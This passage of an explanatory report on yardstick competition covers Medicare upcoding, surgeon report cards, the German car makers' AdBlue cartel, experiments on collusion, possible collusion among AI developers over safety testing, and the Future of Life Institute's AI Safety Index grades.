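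The system seems to have changed how hospitals work. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) cites research showing that the average Medicare patient's hospital stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that patients went home sicker. The new payments began partway through that period, so they may not explain the whole drop.

### Upcoding

In the last row of the table, hospital B turns a loss into a profit without changing the patient's treatment. To gain the same $3,300 by spending less, it would have to cut the cost of the stay by 30%. Moving patients into better-paid groups is called upcoding. The term covers careful recording of real complications, generous readings of the rules and falsification, but only deliberate misstatement is fraud.

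Showing that hospitals change their coding in response to prices is usually hard, because Medicare's prices follow hospitals' costs. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found a case where prices changed for another reason. About 40% of Medicare's diagnosis groups came in pairs, with a higher and a lower price for the same diagnosis. Until 1988, the higher price applied to patients who had complications or were over 69. Officials dropped the age rule after finding that older patients without complications cost little more than younger ones. When they recalculated the weights used to set prices, the higher prices rose by about 11% on average and the lower ones fell by about 6%. Dafny and Dranove estimate that this made recording a complication worth roughly $550 more per admission than before.

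Dafny examined a 20% sample of Medicare admissions from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals classified more patients in the higher-priced groups, especially where the gap between the higher and lower prices had grown most. This brought them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. The response was particularly strong at for-profit hospitals. She found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or treated them more intensively. Hospitals spread the extra money across care for patients with all diagnoses, according to NBER's research summary *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011).

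Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*, compared types of owner. They looked at pneumonia and other respiratory infections, for which the most expensive group paid a hospital about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in that group rose at every type of hospital:

| Type of hospital | Rise in share, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Non-profit throughout | 10 |
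| For-profit throughout | 23 |
| Converted to for-profit | 37 |

Silverman and Skinner found that non-profit hospitals in areas with many for-profit hospitals upcoded almost as much as the for-profits did. They also found that upcoding dropped significantly after 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity.

Hospitals that passed up the extra money were more likely to come under new management. Dafny and Dranove calculated how much each independent hospital could gain by moving every patient from the lower-priced group in a pair to the higher-priced one. Between 1989 and 1992, about 3% of independent hospitals joined a for-profit chain, usually by hiring it to run the hospital. The fifth of hospitals with the most to gain were between 2 and 3 percentage points more likely to join than the fifth with the least. Hospitals that joined then increased their upcoding more than similar hospitals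 that stayed independent. Only 76 hospitals joined in those years, but Dafny and Dranove found no such pattern before 1988, after 1992 or among hospitals that joined non-profit chains.

Because Medicare pays according to averages, upcoding also harms honest hospitals. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with some illness have complications and cost $12,000 each, while the other 60 cost $6,000 each, and Medicare pays each group its average cost. If hospitals across the country relabel 20 of the simpler cases as complicated, the average cost of a case labeled complicated falls to $10,000. After the next recalculation, an honest hospital loses $2,000 on every patient with complications. Medicare has also responded to upcoding by raising all its payments more slowly, which, as Dafny and Dranove point out, punishes every hospital equally.

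### How much of it is gaming?

Recorded complications can rise without hospitals cheating. *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (The Fiscal Times, 2012) reports that hospitals kept poor records of patients' conditions before payment depended on them, and that Medicare expected some upcoding when it introduced the system. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) emphasises that complete records cost money to produce. A hospital with few recorded complications may have healthy patients or careless record-keeping.

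Auditors from the US health department's Office of Inspector General checked hospitals' codes against patients' medical records. In 1985, 20.8% of bills put the patient in the wrong group, and 61.7% of those errors favoured the hospital, costing Medicare $308 million. By 1988 the error rate had fallen to 14.7%, and only 51% of errors favoured the hospital. This seems to conflict with Dafny's finding that upcoding rose after the change in 1988, but the audit covered only the first year of the new prices, and auditors find no error when a hospital simply records genuine complications more thoroughly.

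Upcoding remains a problem. A study of five states found that discharges in the most intensive categories rose 41% between 2011 and 2019, and estimated that they would have risen 13% if coding habits had not changed, according to the abstract in Angry Bear's *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Payment Growth*. ACHI's *Medicare Hospital Payment Models* (January 2026) still listed vulnerability to upcoding among the system's drawbacks. Joiner, Lin and Pantano's *Upcoding in medicare* (2024) found that estimates of the total cost vary widely, partly because researchers use different methods and definitions of upcoding.

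Evidence from a public health service is weaker. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* found that hospitals recorded more complications for diagnoses where complications paid more. At the average price gap, the difference was about 4 percentage points. But the hospitals' coding did not change when the price gaps did, and the link may partly reflect real differences between patients.

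### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The state gave each hospital's raw rate and a rate adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and that November Pennsylvania published adjusted death rates for both hospitals and surgeons. No payments depended on these report cards, but they could affect a surgeon's reputation and number of patients.

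Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why surgeons might respond to report cards by avoiding very ill patients. A surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the state's database doesn't record. A mediocre surgeon can also look as good as better ones by operating only on healthier patients, who do well with almost anyone. And because each surgeon performs few operations, a couple of unlucky deaths can put a good surgeon at the bottom of the list. In one survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had begun to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

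Dranove and colleagues tested this with the records of nearly all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack or a bypass between 1987 and 1994. They measured how ill patients had been by how much hospitals had spent on them in the year before, then compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with that elsewhere. Heart attack patients served as a check, because hospitals have little chance to choose whom they admit in an emergency.

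| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Heart attack patients became sicker at about the same rate everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, the patients who received bypass surgery were healthier on average than before. A fuller analysis of hospitals over the whole period estimated the relative fall in the severity of bypass patients' illness at between 4% and 5%. Bypass surgery after a heart attack also became more common in the two states, with the whole increase among healthier patients.

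Sicker patients, identified by Dranove and colleagues as the 29% of heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, did worse. Compared with similar patients elsewhere, their chance of returning to hospital within a year with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, against a usual rate of about 9%, and their chance of another heart attack rose by about half a point. Deaths among them also rose in one version of the analysis, but not in another. Healthier patients gained slightly. Average hospital spending rose by about 4%, though the rise was not statistically significant in a comparison with neighbouring states only. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

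How the harm came about is less certain. Compared with the rest of the country, sicker heart attack patients in the two states were about as likely as before to have a bypass. But they had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery, and they waited longer for treatment. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of very ill patients, including treatments that did not count towards the published death rates.

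### The case for the report cards

Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements. Deaths after bypass surgery fell, some poorly rated hospitals changed how they worked, and highly rated ones attracted more patients. Dranove and colleagues reproduced the fall in deaths with their own data when they looked only at people who had a bypass. In that group, the report cards seemed to reduce deaths within a year by about 1 percentage point, which they attribute to the change in who had the operation.

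For example, suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Ninety have a 2% risk of dying in surgery. The other ten are sicker than their records suggest, and their risk of dying is 20% with surgery and 30% without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about 3.8 patients die. If the surgeon turns away the sicker ten, the published death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, but deaths among the original 100 rise to about 4.8.

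The mix of patients at each hospital can also change because patients choose different surgeons. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Health Care Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients*, point out that for the first three years of the 1990s, Pennsylvania's surgeons had a reason to select patients but patients had no access to the report cards, so any selection in those years must have come from the surgeons. Dranove and colleagues measured the effect in Pennsylvania from 1993, when both surgeons and patients could respond to the report cards, so their figures for bypass patients may combine surgeons' selection with patients' choices. This is less of a problem for their findings about harm, which cover all heart attack patients regardless of who treated them.

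Some of the movement between hospitals was useful. Dranove and colleagues found that teaching hospitals, which they assumed to be better, treated a growing share of the most severely ill. The Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (2005) later reported that New York's report cards also gave Black patients more equal access to information about surgeons' quality, though they did not remove the gap in access to the best surgeons.

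Dranove and colleagues studied at most the first four years of the report cards. Over a longer period, weak surgeons may give up bypass surgery and others may improve their skills. The researchers accept that these gains could outweigh the early harm.

### Quality that nobody measures

Medicare's fixed payments created a different worry. A hospital can spend less than average because it is well run or because it sends patients home too early, and its accounts look the same in both cases. In Tangerås's model, the cost of treating a patient depends on three things:

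cost per patient = underlying cost + spending on quality − savings from managers' effort

The regulator sees only the total, so if it rewards a low total, managers can earn the reward either by working harder or by spending less on quality. Economists call this a multitask problem. When someone has several tasks and their pay depends on only some of them, the others tend to suffer.

Tangerås notes that fixed payments can also encourage hospitals to improve care. A hospital receives the full rate for each extra patient, so better care can cover its own cost if it attracts enough of them. Hospitals might then provide too little quality or too much, depending on how strongly patients respond. He cites a 1991 survey of research that found little direct evidence that the new payments had made care worse. He expects the risk of worse care to be greatest for treatments such as setting broken legs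 and delivering babies, where patients mostly go to the nearest hospital regardless of quality.

Shleifer's original rule would be worse for quality than Medicare's version. The price it sets covers only the running cost of serving a customer, so a firm makes no profit on an extra customer and has no reason to attract one with better quality. *Yardstick Competition when Quality is Endogenous*, a theoretical paper on hospitals, concludes that quality would fall to zero under this rule. It finds that a single price based on average total cost usually works better, though not perfectly.

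Tangerås's remedy is to add a bonus that depends on both cost and quality. The regulator pays a hospital a share of the amount by which its cost is below its peers' average, and the share is larger if the hospital's quality rating is high.

Suppose the payment and the peers' average cost are both $9,900, and a hospital spends $9,400 per patient. It could spend another $50 on better care, which would raise its chance of a high rating from 20% to 80% but attract no extra patients. The bonus is 50% of the cost difference with a high rating and 10% with a low one.

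| | Cost | Profit without the bonus | Expected bonus | Expected profit with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | $9,400 | $500 | $90 | $590 |
| $50 more on care | $9,450 | $450 | $189 | $639 |

Without the bonus, better care costs the hospital $50 per patient. With it, the hospital comes out $49 ahead.

The bonus does not help a hospital whose costs are above average. Its cost difference is negative, so it would pay a penalty, and a high rating would make the penalty larger. This fits Tangerås's view that the most productive hospitals should spend the most on quality and treat most of the patients. He admits that a policy of unequal care would be hard to defend politically.

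The remedy also needs a reliable measure of quality, which was missing in the first place. If regulators have one, yardstick competition can in theory lower costs and raise quality, because comparing hospitals makes it harder for an efficient one to pass itself off as inefficient. The money saved can pay for better care. Tangerås found in a later version of the work, *Yardstick Competition and Quality* (2009), that spending on quality could rise or fall after a regulator introduces comparison.

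### Choosing what to adjust for

Comparing hospitals without adjusting for how sick their patients are would punish those that take the sickest. But the adjustment lets hospitals improve their results by making their patients appear sicker. A good adjustment has to predict costs or deaths well and be hard for hospitals to influence, and these two aims often conflict.

Medicare's 1988 change made its payments more accurate but also easier to manipulate. Age was a poor guide to a patient's costs, and complications were a better one. But the hospital's own staff recorded the complications, which made them easier to misreport than age. The typical hospital could have raised its Medicare revenue by about 1.3% in 1987, and by about 6.3% in 1988, by moving every patient in a lower-priced group to the higher-priced group of the same pair. Thames Water objected to Ofwat's count of pumping stations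 for a similar reason.

Even with more detailed adjustment, surgeons can still select patients if they know things about them that the database doesn't record. Dranove and colleagues suggest counting everyone with a given illness, whatever treatment they receive, so that a surgeon cannot improve the figures by declining to operate. They found no robust evidence of selection in California and Wisconsin, which published death rates by illness, but this is only weak support for the approach because they doubted that those report cards had much effect on anyone during the period. Developers of AI models similarly know more than outsiders when they choose which of their own test results to publish.

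Outside checks can also limit gaming. In 1995 Medicare hired two independent centres to verify hospitals' coding, and federal investigators had already begun pursuing health care fraud much more actively. Upcoding for pneumonia fell soon afterwards, but the checks, lawsuits and bad publicity came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

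## Car makers that agreed to limit exhaust cleaning

Germany has only a few big car makers, so they could collude more easily than thousands of hospitals could. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken that law by agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the rules required.

### The agreement on AdBlue

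Diesel engines emit harmful nitrogen oxides. Selective catalytic reduction removes them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust from a separate tank. From June 2009 to October 2014, the companies discussed this technology at regular technical meetings. According to the Commission's press release, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use.

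These figures affect how clean the exhaust can be, because

average AdBlue use = tank size ÷ distance between refills

Suppose the companies settle on a 16-litre tank and 16,000 km between refills. A car can then use at most 1 litre per 1,000 km. An engineer who wants to use 1.5 litres to remove more nitrogen oxides needs a 24-litre tank or a refill about every 10,700 km, and either would break the agreement.

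Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, said that all the companies had the technology to clean better than the law required. Because they exchanged their plans, they no longer had to wonder whether a rival would use it. The Commission treated this as an infringement "by object", an agreement that is anti-competitive by its nature, so it did not have to prove any effect on the market. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that arguing they had never carried out the agreement did not help the companies.

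The fines came to €875 million. Volkswagen had to pay close to €500 million and BMW close to €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. Volkswagen also received a reduction for providing evidence. The Commission took 10% off for all three because they admitted taking part, and another 20% because this kind of case was new. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) points out that earlier cartel decisions had involved price fixing, market sharing, limits on output or bid-rigging, and that none had rested solely on a limit to technical development.

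The decision does not show how much extra pollution the agreement caused, if any. The Commission did not examine whether the companies' cars met the emission limits or did better. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* states that BMW consistently built tanks much larger than the agreed sizes, and that the Commission recognised this. BMW also added a second device that stores nitrogen oxides, which it says lowered AdBlue consumption. The Commission dropped a related charge about particle filters for petrol cars because it had too little evidence. It also found no sign that the companies had coordinated their use of illegal "defeat devices", which cheat emissions tests.

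### How an agreement hides what is achievable

The legal limit on nitrogen oxides was an absolute standard of 180 milligrams per kilometre for new diesel models from 2009 and 80 from 2014, so the case did not involve yardstick competition. But it shows how firms can hide what is achievable, and yardstick competition works only if comparing firms reveals that.

Suppose five car makers could all get down to 40 milligrams but agree to stop at about 75. A regulator who sets the next limit by looking at cars on sale will think even 70 is ambitious. Under a relative standard, the agreement would do damage immediately, because the group's average of 75 would be the standard. With an absolute limit of 80, the agreement at least cannot push emissions above 80.

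Comparing the five car makers with one another would reveal nothing unusual, because their results would be similar. Comparing them with a car maker outside the group might reveal the agreement, and so might testing what the technology could do. Ofwat had a similar problem with water companies that all spent too little on their pipes, though no one has suggested that they agreed to do so.

In a later case, the Commission fined 15 car makers and their European trade association about €458 million in April 2025 for a cartel over the recycling of scrapped vehicles, according to Recycling Magazine's *Commission fines car manufacturers over end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel*. The British decision on the same conduct, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), also covers advertising.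 If rivals agree not to advertise how much of a car can be recycled, buyers cannot tell which car is better in that respect, even if the cars differ a good deal.

### Collusion as a repeated game

Shleifer's original scheme repays firms' average spending on cutting costs, so identical firms gain nothing by all agreeing not to cut costs. Firms have a reason to collude when the regulator can't see some of the work, such as long hours or difficult negotiations with suppliers, and so doesn't repay it.

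Take two firms that each sell 100 units. Each may charge a price equal to the other's unit cost, and each also receives a fixed fee of 100. Cutting unit cost from 10 to 8 takes effort that the firm values at 100, which the regulator does not repay. One firm's profit depends on both choices:

| | The other firm cuts to 8 | The other firm stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| This firm cuts to 8 | 0 | 200 |
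| This firm stays at 10 | −100 | 100 |

If both cut, price equals cost and the fee only covers the effort, so each earns 0. If neither cuts, each keeps its fee of 100. A firm that cuts alone sells 100 units at 10 that cost it 8 each, making 200 on its sales. Its fee again covers the effort, so it ends up with 200. The other firm loses 200 on its sales but keeps its fee of 100, so it ends up at −100.

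Cutting is worth 100 more than staying at 10, whatever the other firm does. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. If they meet only once, both should cut, although both would be better off if neither did.

Regulated firms usually meet again. Suppose they agree to stay at 10, and that if either firm ever cuts, both will cut in every later period. Whether the agreement holds depends on the discount factor *δ*, which is the value today of 1 earned in the next period. Colluding for ever is worth

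100 + 100*δ* + 100*δ*² + … = 100 ÷ (1 − *δ*)

A car maker that breaks the agreement earns 200 now and nothing afterwards. Collusion therefore holds if 100 ÷ (1 − *δ*) is at least 200, that is, if *δ* is at least one half.

Most firms are more patient than that. If a regulator reviews prices every five years, as Ofwat does, a firm that discounts the future at 5% a year has a discount factor of about 0.78 between reviews. It would prefer to break the agreement only if it discounted the future at more than about 15% a year. The threat of punishment also works only if each firm knows what the other did, which is easy when the regulator publishes every firm's costs.

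### Experiments on collusion

In theory, collusion can last, but it may not, because competing in every period is also an equilibrium. Economists have therefore tested it in the laboratory. In *Collusion under yardstick competition*, Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004) had students at Tilburg University play regulated monopolies in 29 pairs, for 50 rounds and for real money. The players couldn't chat, so any collusion had to be tacit. In each round, both players chose a cost, learned the highest price they could charge and then set a price. That maximum was the other firm's cost for 16 pairs, as in Shleifer's rule, and the average of both firms' costs for the other 13.

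| | Shleifer's rule | Shared average |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost if firms compete | 4 | 13.1 |
| Cost under full collusion | 20 | 20 |
| Pairs that colluded perfectly in over half the rounds | 56% | under 20% |
| Average number of perfectly collusive rounds | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Benefit to firms and customers together, as a share of the maximum | 76% | 88% |

In theory, Shleifer's rule should have brought the full benefit and the shared average only 91% of it. Instead, the shared average brought more, because firms earn so little by competing under Shleifer's rule. Under that rule, a firm could expect 144 points a round from competing and 400 from colluding. Under the shared average, it could expect 353 from competing.

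The players came to collude by reacting to each other. A player whose cost had been lower than the other's raised it in the next round more than half the time. Potters and colleagues suggest that Shleifer's rule makes raising one's cost a clearer signal, because a high cost raises only the other firm's price. Collusion fell towards the end of the 50 rounds, when few rounds remained in which to benefit from it.

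Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder ran similar experiments at the University of Groningen, but let players chat anonymously before each choice. Groups of two or three played at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The best cost for a cartel was 12. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, report how often everyone in a group chose it:

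| Firms' shares of the market | Shared average | Shleifer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 56% | 74% |
| Two-thirds, one-third | 43% | 56% |
| Three equal firms | 72% | 63% |
| Half, quarter, quarter | 58% | 26% |
| Half, third, sixth | 34% | 44% |
| All groups | 53% | 53% |

With two equal firms, Shleifer's rule again led to more collusion, though the difference was not statistically significant. Across all groups, the two rules did equally badly. But when collusion failed, Shleifer's rule reduced costs further, so its prices were slightly lower overall. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter less than the first experiment suggested, at least when firms can talk.

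Differences in firm size matter more. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017) found that these differences hinder collusion under the shared average. In the group where one firm is twice as big as the other, the smaller firm earns as much by competing as in the cartel, so theory predicts that no cartel will last. Players still colluded in 43% of rounds, which suggests that talking can sustain agreements the theory rules out.

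The evidence on how the number of firms affects collusion is less settled. The 2017 article concludes that adding more firms of equal size may make collusion easier. In an earlier report on the same project, *Samenspanning bij maatstafconcurrentie* (2013), Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder found no significant difference in collusion between two and three players. They added that in other cartel experiments, collusion almost disappears with more than three.

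The 2015 experiments also tested a frontier yardstick. Two firms of unequal size chose the cost a cartel would choose in 92% of rounds. Under this yardstick, a firm that cuts its cost below its rival's also cuts its price by the same amount, so it gains nothing. One low-cost firm can still show that the others' costs are too high, but only if it has some other reason to cut its costs. The 92% is not clear evidence of a cartel, because the same cost is also an equilibrium for firms that act separately, though customers pay the high price in both cases.

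The players were students, and nobody could fine them for colluding. Real companies risk penalties, but their managers also have years to get to know each other.

### Making collusion unprofitable

A regulator can reward a firm for breaking the agreement. In the game above, suppose it pays an extra 200 to a firm that cuts its cost alone. Breaking the agreement now brings 400, and collusion holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.75. With a reward of 800, the threshold rises to 0.9. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) analyses a similar game in which two firms with identical costs report them to a regulator. If one reports high costs and the other low, the regulator knows which one is lying. Fining the liar makes honesty an equilibrium, but lying together remains one too, because the regulator can't detect a lie when the reports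 match. Rewarding the honest firm can make honesty the best choice in a single round whatever the other firm does, though Chong and Huet accept that breaking up a long-lasting cartel may take an unrealistically large reward. Daimler's immunity also rewarded a firm for breaking an agreement, but the firm earned it by confessing rather than by making a cleaner car.

Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, looks for the best regulatory scheme under which firms never gain by colluding. In his model, firms agree to collude before they learn their own costs, and they cannot communicate afterwards. Collusion then harms society only if the firms can commit to paying each other. If they can, the regulator has to accept more inefficiency from firms with low productivity, but it gets closer to full efficiency from the productive ones.

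The earlier cost figures help explain why. Suppose two firms both start at a unit cost of 9 but tell the regulator that they start at 10. The regulator asks them to reach 8 and pays each firm 100, the cost of getting there from 10. Getting there from 9 costs only 25, so each firm keeps 75. Because their reports match, the regulator can't detect the lie by comparing them. To remove the incentive to lie, it would have to let firms that truthfully report 9 earn 75 as well. It can reduce this sum by asking less of firms that report 10. If they have to reach only 9 and receive 25, a lying firm gains only 25, though it does no work. But firms that really do start at 10 then stop at 9, and serving their customers costs 925 instead of 900.

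Tangerås also finds that when firms collude, the benefit of comparing them vanishes as their private information becomes almost perfectly correlated. Colluding firms in the same position want to tell the same lie, so a second report adds hardly anything to the first. If the firms did not collude, such high correlation would make comparison most useful, because each firm's report would be an excellent check on the other's. An overseer who chooses very similar comparators to remove shared luck therefore relies heavily on them not colluding.

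### Contact between AI companies

AI companies have good reasons to talk to one another about safety. A company that discovers a trick for getting dangerous instructions out of one model can warn the rest, since the trick may work on other models too. Companies can also share ways to test for rare but serious dangers.

The best-known forum for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum supports safety research, publishes guidance on good practice and helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses, but it can't regulate them. Its members include several of the companies that an overseer would most want to compare.

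Developers could also use the same contact to agree on a low common standard. Safeguards for AI models use computing power and sometimes annoy users by blocking harmless requests, much as cleaner exhaust uses more AdBlue. Developers could agree to test new models for no more than two weeks, or to publish results for only a short list of dangers. They would then all look equally careful, and an overseer would not learn what a longer test might find. This is conjecture based on the car makers' case and does not describe anything the Forum has done.

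AI developers need an agreement to limit safety work only if they would otherwise compete on safety. If nobody rewards safer models, each developer may do little safety work even without an agreement, and outsiders will see the same result. A company can also signal its intentions to rivals without meeting them, for instance by publishing a policy that ties its safeguards to what they do.

There are few leading AI developers, and they release new models often, so each would soon notice if another broke an agreement. But they differ in size and strategy, and some are outside the Forum, which would make an agreement harder to maintain. A developer that hopes one release will give it a lasting lead may also care little about how its rivals might punish it later.

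Two experiments on ordinary markets suggest that the form of contact between firms affects prices. In one that Andres reports, prices rose strongly when firms had merely agreed to meet, but communication raised prices only if it was very explicit about how the cartel would behave. The effect disappeared when a firm openly refused contact. Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, found that legal cooperation in one market can lead to higher prices in another, most likely where competition is moderate. Neither experiment involved safety, but both give some reason to keep discussions of prices and launch dates out of safety meetings.

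### Antitrust law and safety cooperation

People who want more room for cooperation argue that competition can make AI less safe. A company that delays a model for further tests may lose customers to one that does not, so each might accept a delay only if the others did too. But an agreement to delay also restricts what customers can buy, which makes it legally risky. Even if a court would approve the agreement, fear of an investigation could stop companies from trying. They say governments should offer an exemption, or at least clear guidance.

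The opposing argument is that companies can describe almost any restriction as a safety measure. The US Supreme Court rejected such a defence in 1978, when a society of engineers claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Established companies could also agree on requirements that small rivals cannot afford. Vestager described the car makers' case as legitimate technical cooperation that had gone wrong, which suggests that companies can start with good intentions and still end up breaking competition law.

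Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*, a law firm's analysis, notes that European law already lets rivals work together on environmental goals if this helps competition and is not cover for a cartel. In the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter sent on the day of the decision, the head of its competition department listed the kinds of cooperation between the car makers that he saw no reason to investigate further. The last column of this table adds a possible AI equivalent for each kind.

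| What the car makers did | The competition department's view | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised the neck of the AdBlue tank | Acceptable: every bottle and pump fits, with no apparent effect on cleaning | A common format for reporting test results |
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Acceptable: each company remains free to demand more | A minimum set of safety tests |
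| Discussed where drivers would refill | Acceptable if companies share only anonymous, combined data on demand | Combined figures on attempted misuse |
| Prepared a common position on future emissions law | Acceptable if they use it only to influence legislation | A joint response to a proposed AI law |
| Agreed on tank sizes and distances between refills | Illegal: capable of limiting cleaning beyond the legal requirement | A maximum length for safety tests |

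The equivalents are only analogies. The letter gives the view of one authority's officials about cars and is not a formal decision. It does suggest a useful distinction between an agreed minimum, which leaves each company free to do better, and an agreed maximum, which does not. A minimum can still become a maximum in practice if every company treats it as the normal amount of work, so an overseer can check whether any company ever exceeds it.

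An agreed delay fits the distinction less neatly, because it could make models safer and still break competition law by limiting supply. Governments can avoid the problem by requiring the tests or the delay, since companies that obey a law do not need a private agreement. But if governments ask the companies how much testing is feasible, the companies again have a reason to understate it.

Secret agreements are hard to detect from outside. Daimler revealed the exhaust cartel and escaped a fine, and the same company, by then named Mercedes-Benz, did the same with the recycling cartel. The Commission offers immunity to companies that confess, and individuals can report a cartel anonymously through its encrypted system. An overseer of AI companies would probably also depend on insiders to report an agreement to limit safety work.

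## Scorecards that grade AI companies

Several groups publish scorecards that grade AI companies on safety. No payments or penalties depend on the grades, so if the scorecards change companies' behavior, they do it by embarrassing those that do badly. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. The index's fourth edition came out in July.

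### How the Index works

The Index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Mistral from France. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators): how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too
- current harms (9): results on public safety tests, privacy, major incidents and military use
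- safety frameworks (4): the company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards
- existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing (10): what the company publishes, which voluntary commitments it has signed and how it lobbies

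Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then grade the companies from A to F, each covering the domains they know best. The indicators have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides how much a lawsuit should count against a good test result. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point.

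The institute gives reviewers grading scales "based on absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings", so in principle all nine companies could earn an A or all nine could fail.

### Rank and grade

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
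| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | D− |

The letter grades in the table match the scores rounded down. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one passage of the Index gives the company that grade.

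Anthropic ranks first, but with only a C+. If every company had scored a full point higher, Anthropic would have a B+ and no company would have failed, but the order would be the same.

Rank and grade differ most in existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI share first place there with a D+, and six of the nine companies have an F. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit safety strategy, and placed them above the rest only for their research and their support for outside researchers. Averaging the six domains partly hides this weakness, because a company can make up for a poor plan to control future AI by publishing a lot about its current models. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic would average about 2.9, a B−.

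The reviewers also noticed shared failures. None of the nine companies had tested the models in the Index with a human uplift trial, which measures how much an AI model improves people's ability to cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than rivals' even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

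A company's rank can also rise because others get worse. Meta moved up from sixth to fourth, but its grade rose only from a D to a D+. The grades of two companies it overtook, xAI and Z.ai, fell.

### How firm are the grades?

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose three reviewers grade a domain, and one gives a company a C where another expert would have given an A. The company's domain average would be 0.67 lower and its overall score 0.11 lower. That is more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, or the 0.05 by which xAI missed a D−. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much more reliable.

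In practice the standards may not be entirely absolute. Reviewers see the evidence on all nine companies together, and the institute's summary praises Anthropic's "comparatively detailed" safety framework. If a reviewer's idea of a C depends on what AI companies usually do, the grades will change as the industry does.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers are known to be worried about advanced AI. Less worried experts might have given higher grades. But a strict panel lowers every company's score, so it affects the ranking less than the grades, and readers who distrust the panel can still learn something from the ranking.

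Differences in the companies' circumstances also weaken the ranking. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. In China, government rules and standards cover some of what American companies cover in voluntary policies. The institute gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules but leaves them to decide how much to allow for the difference. Ofwat, by contrast, adjusts for hilly areas using a published formula that companies can challenge.

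### Evidence that companies control

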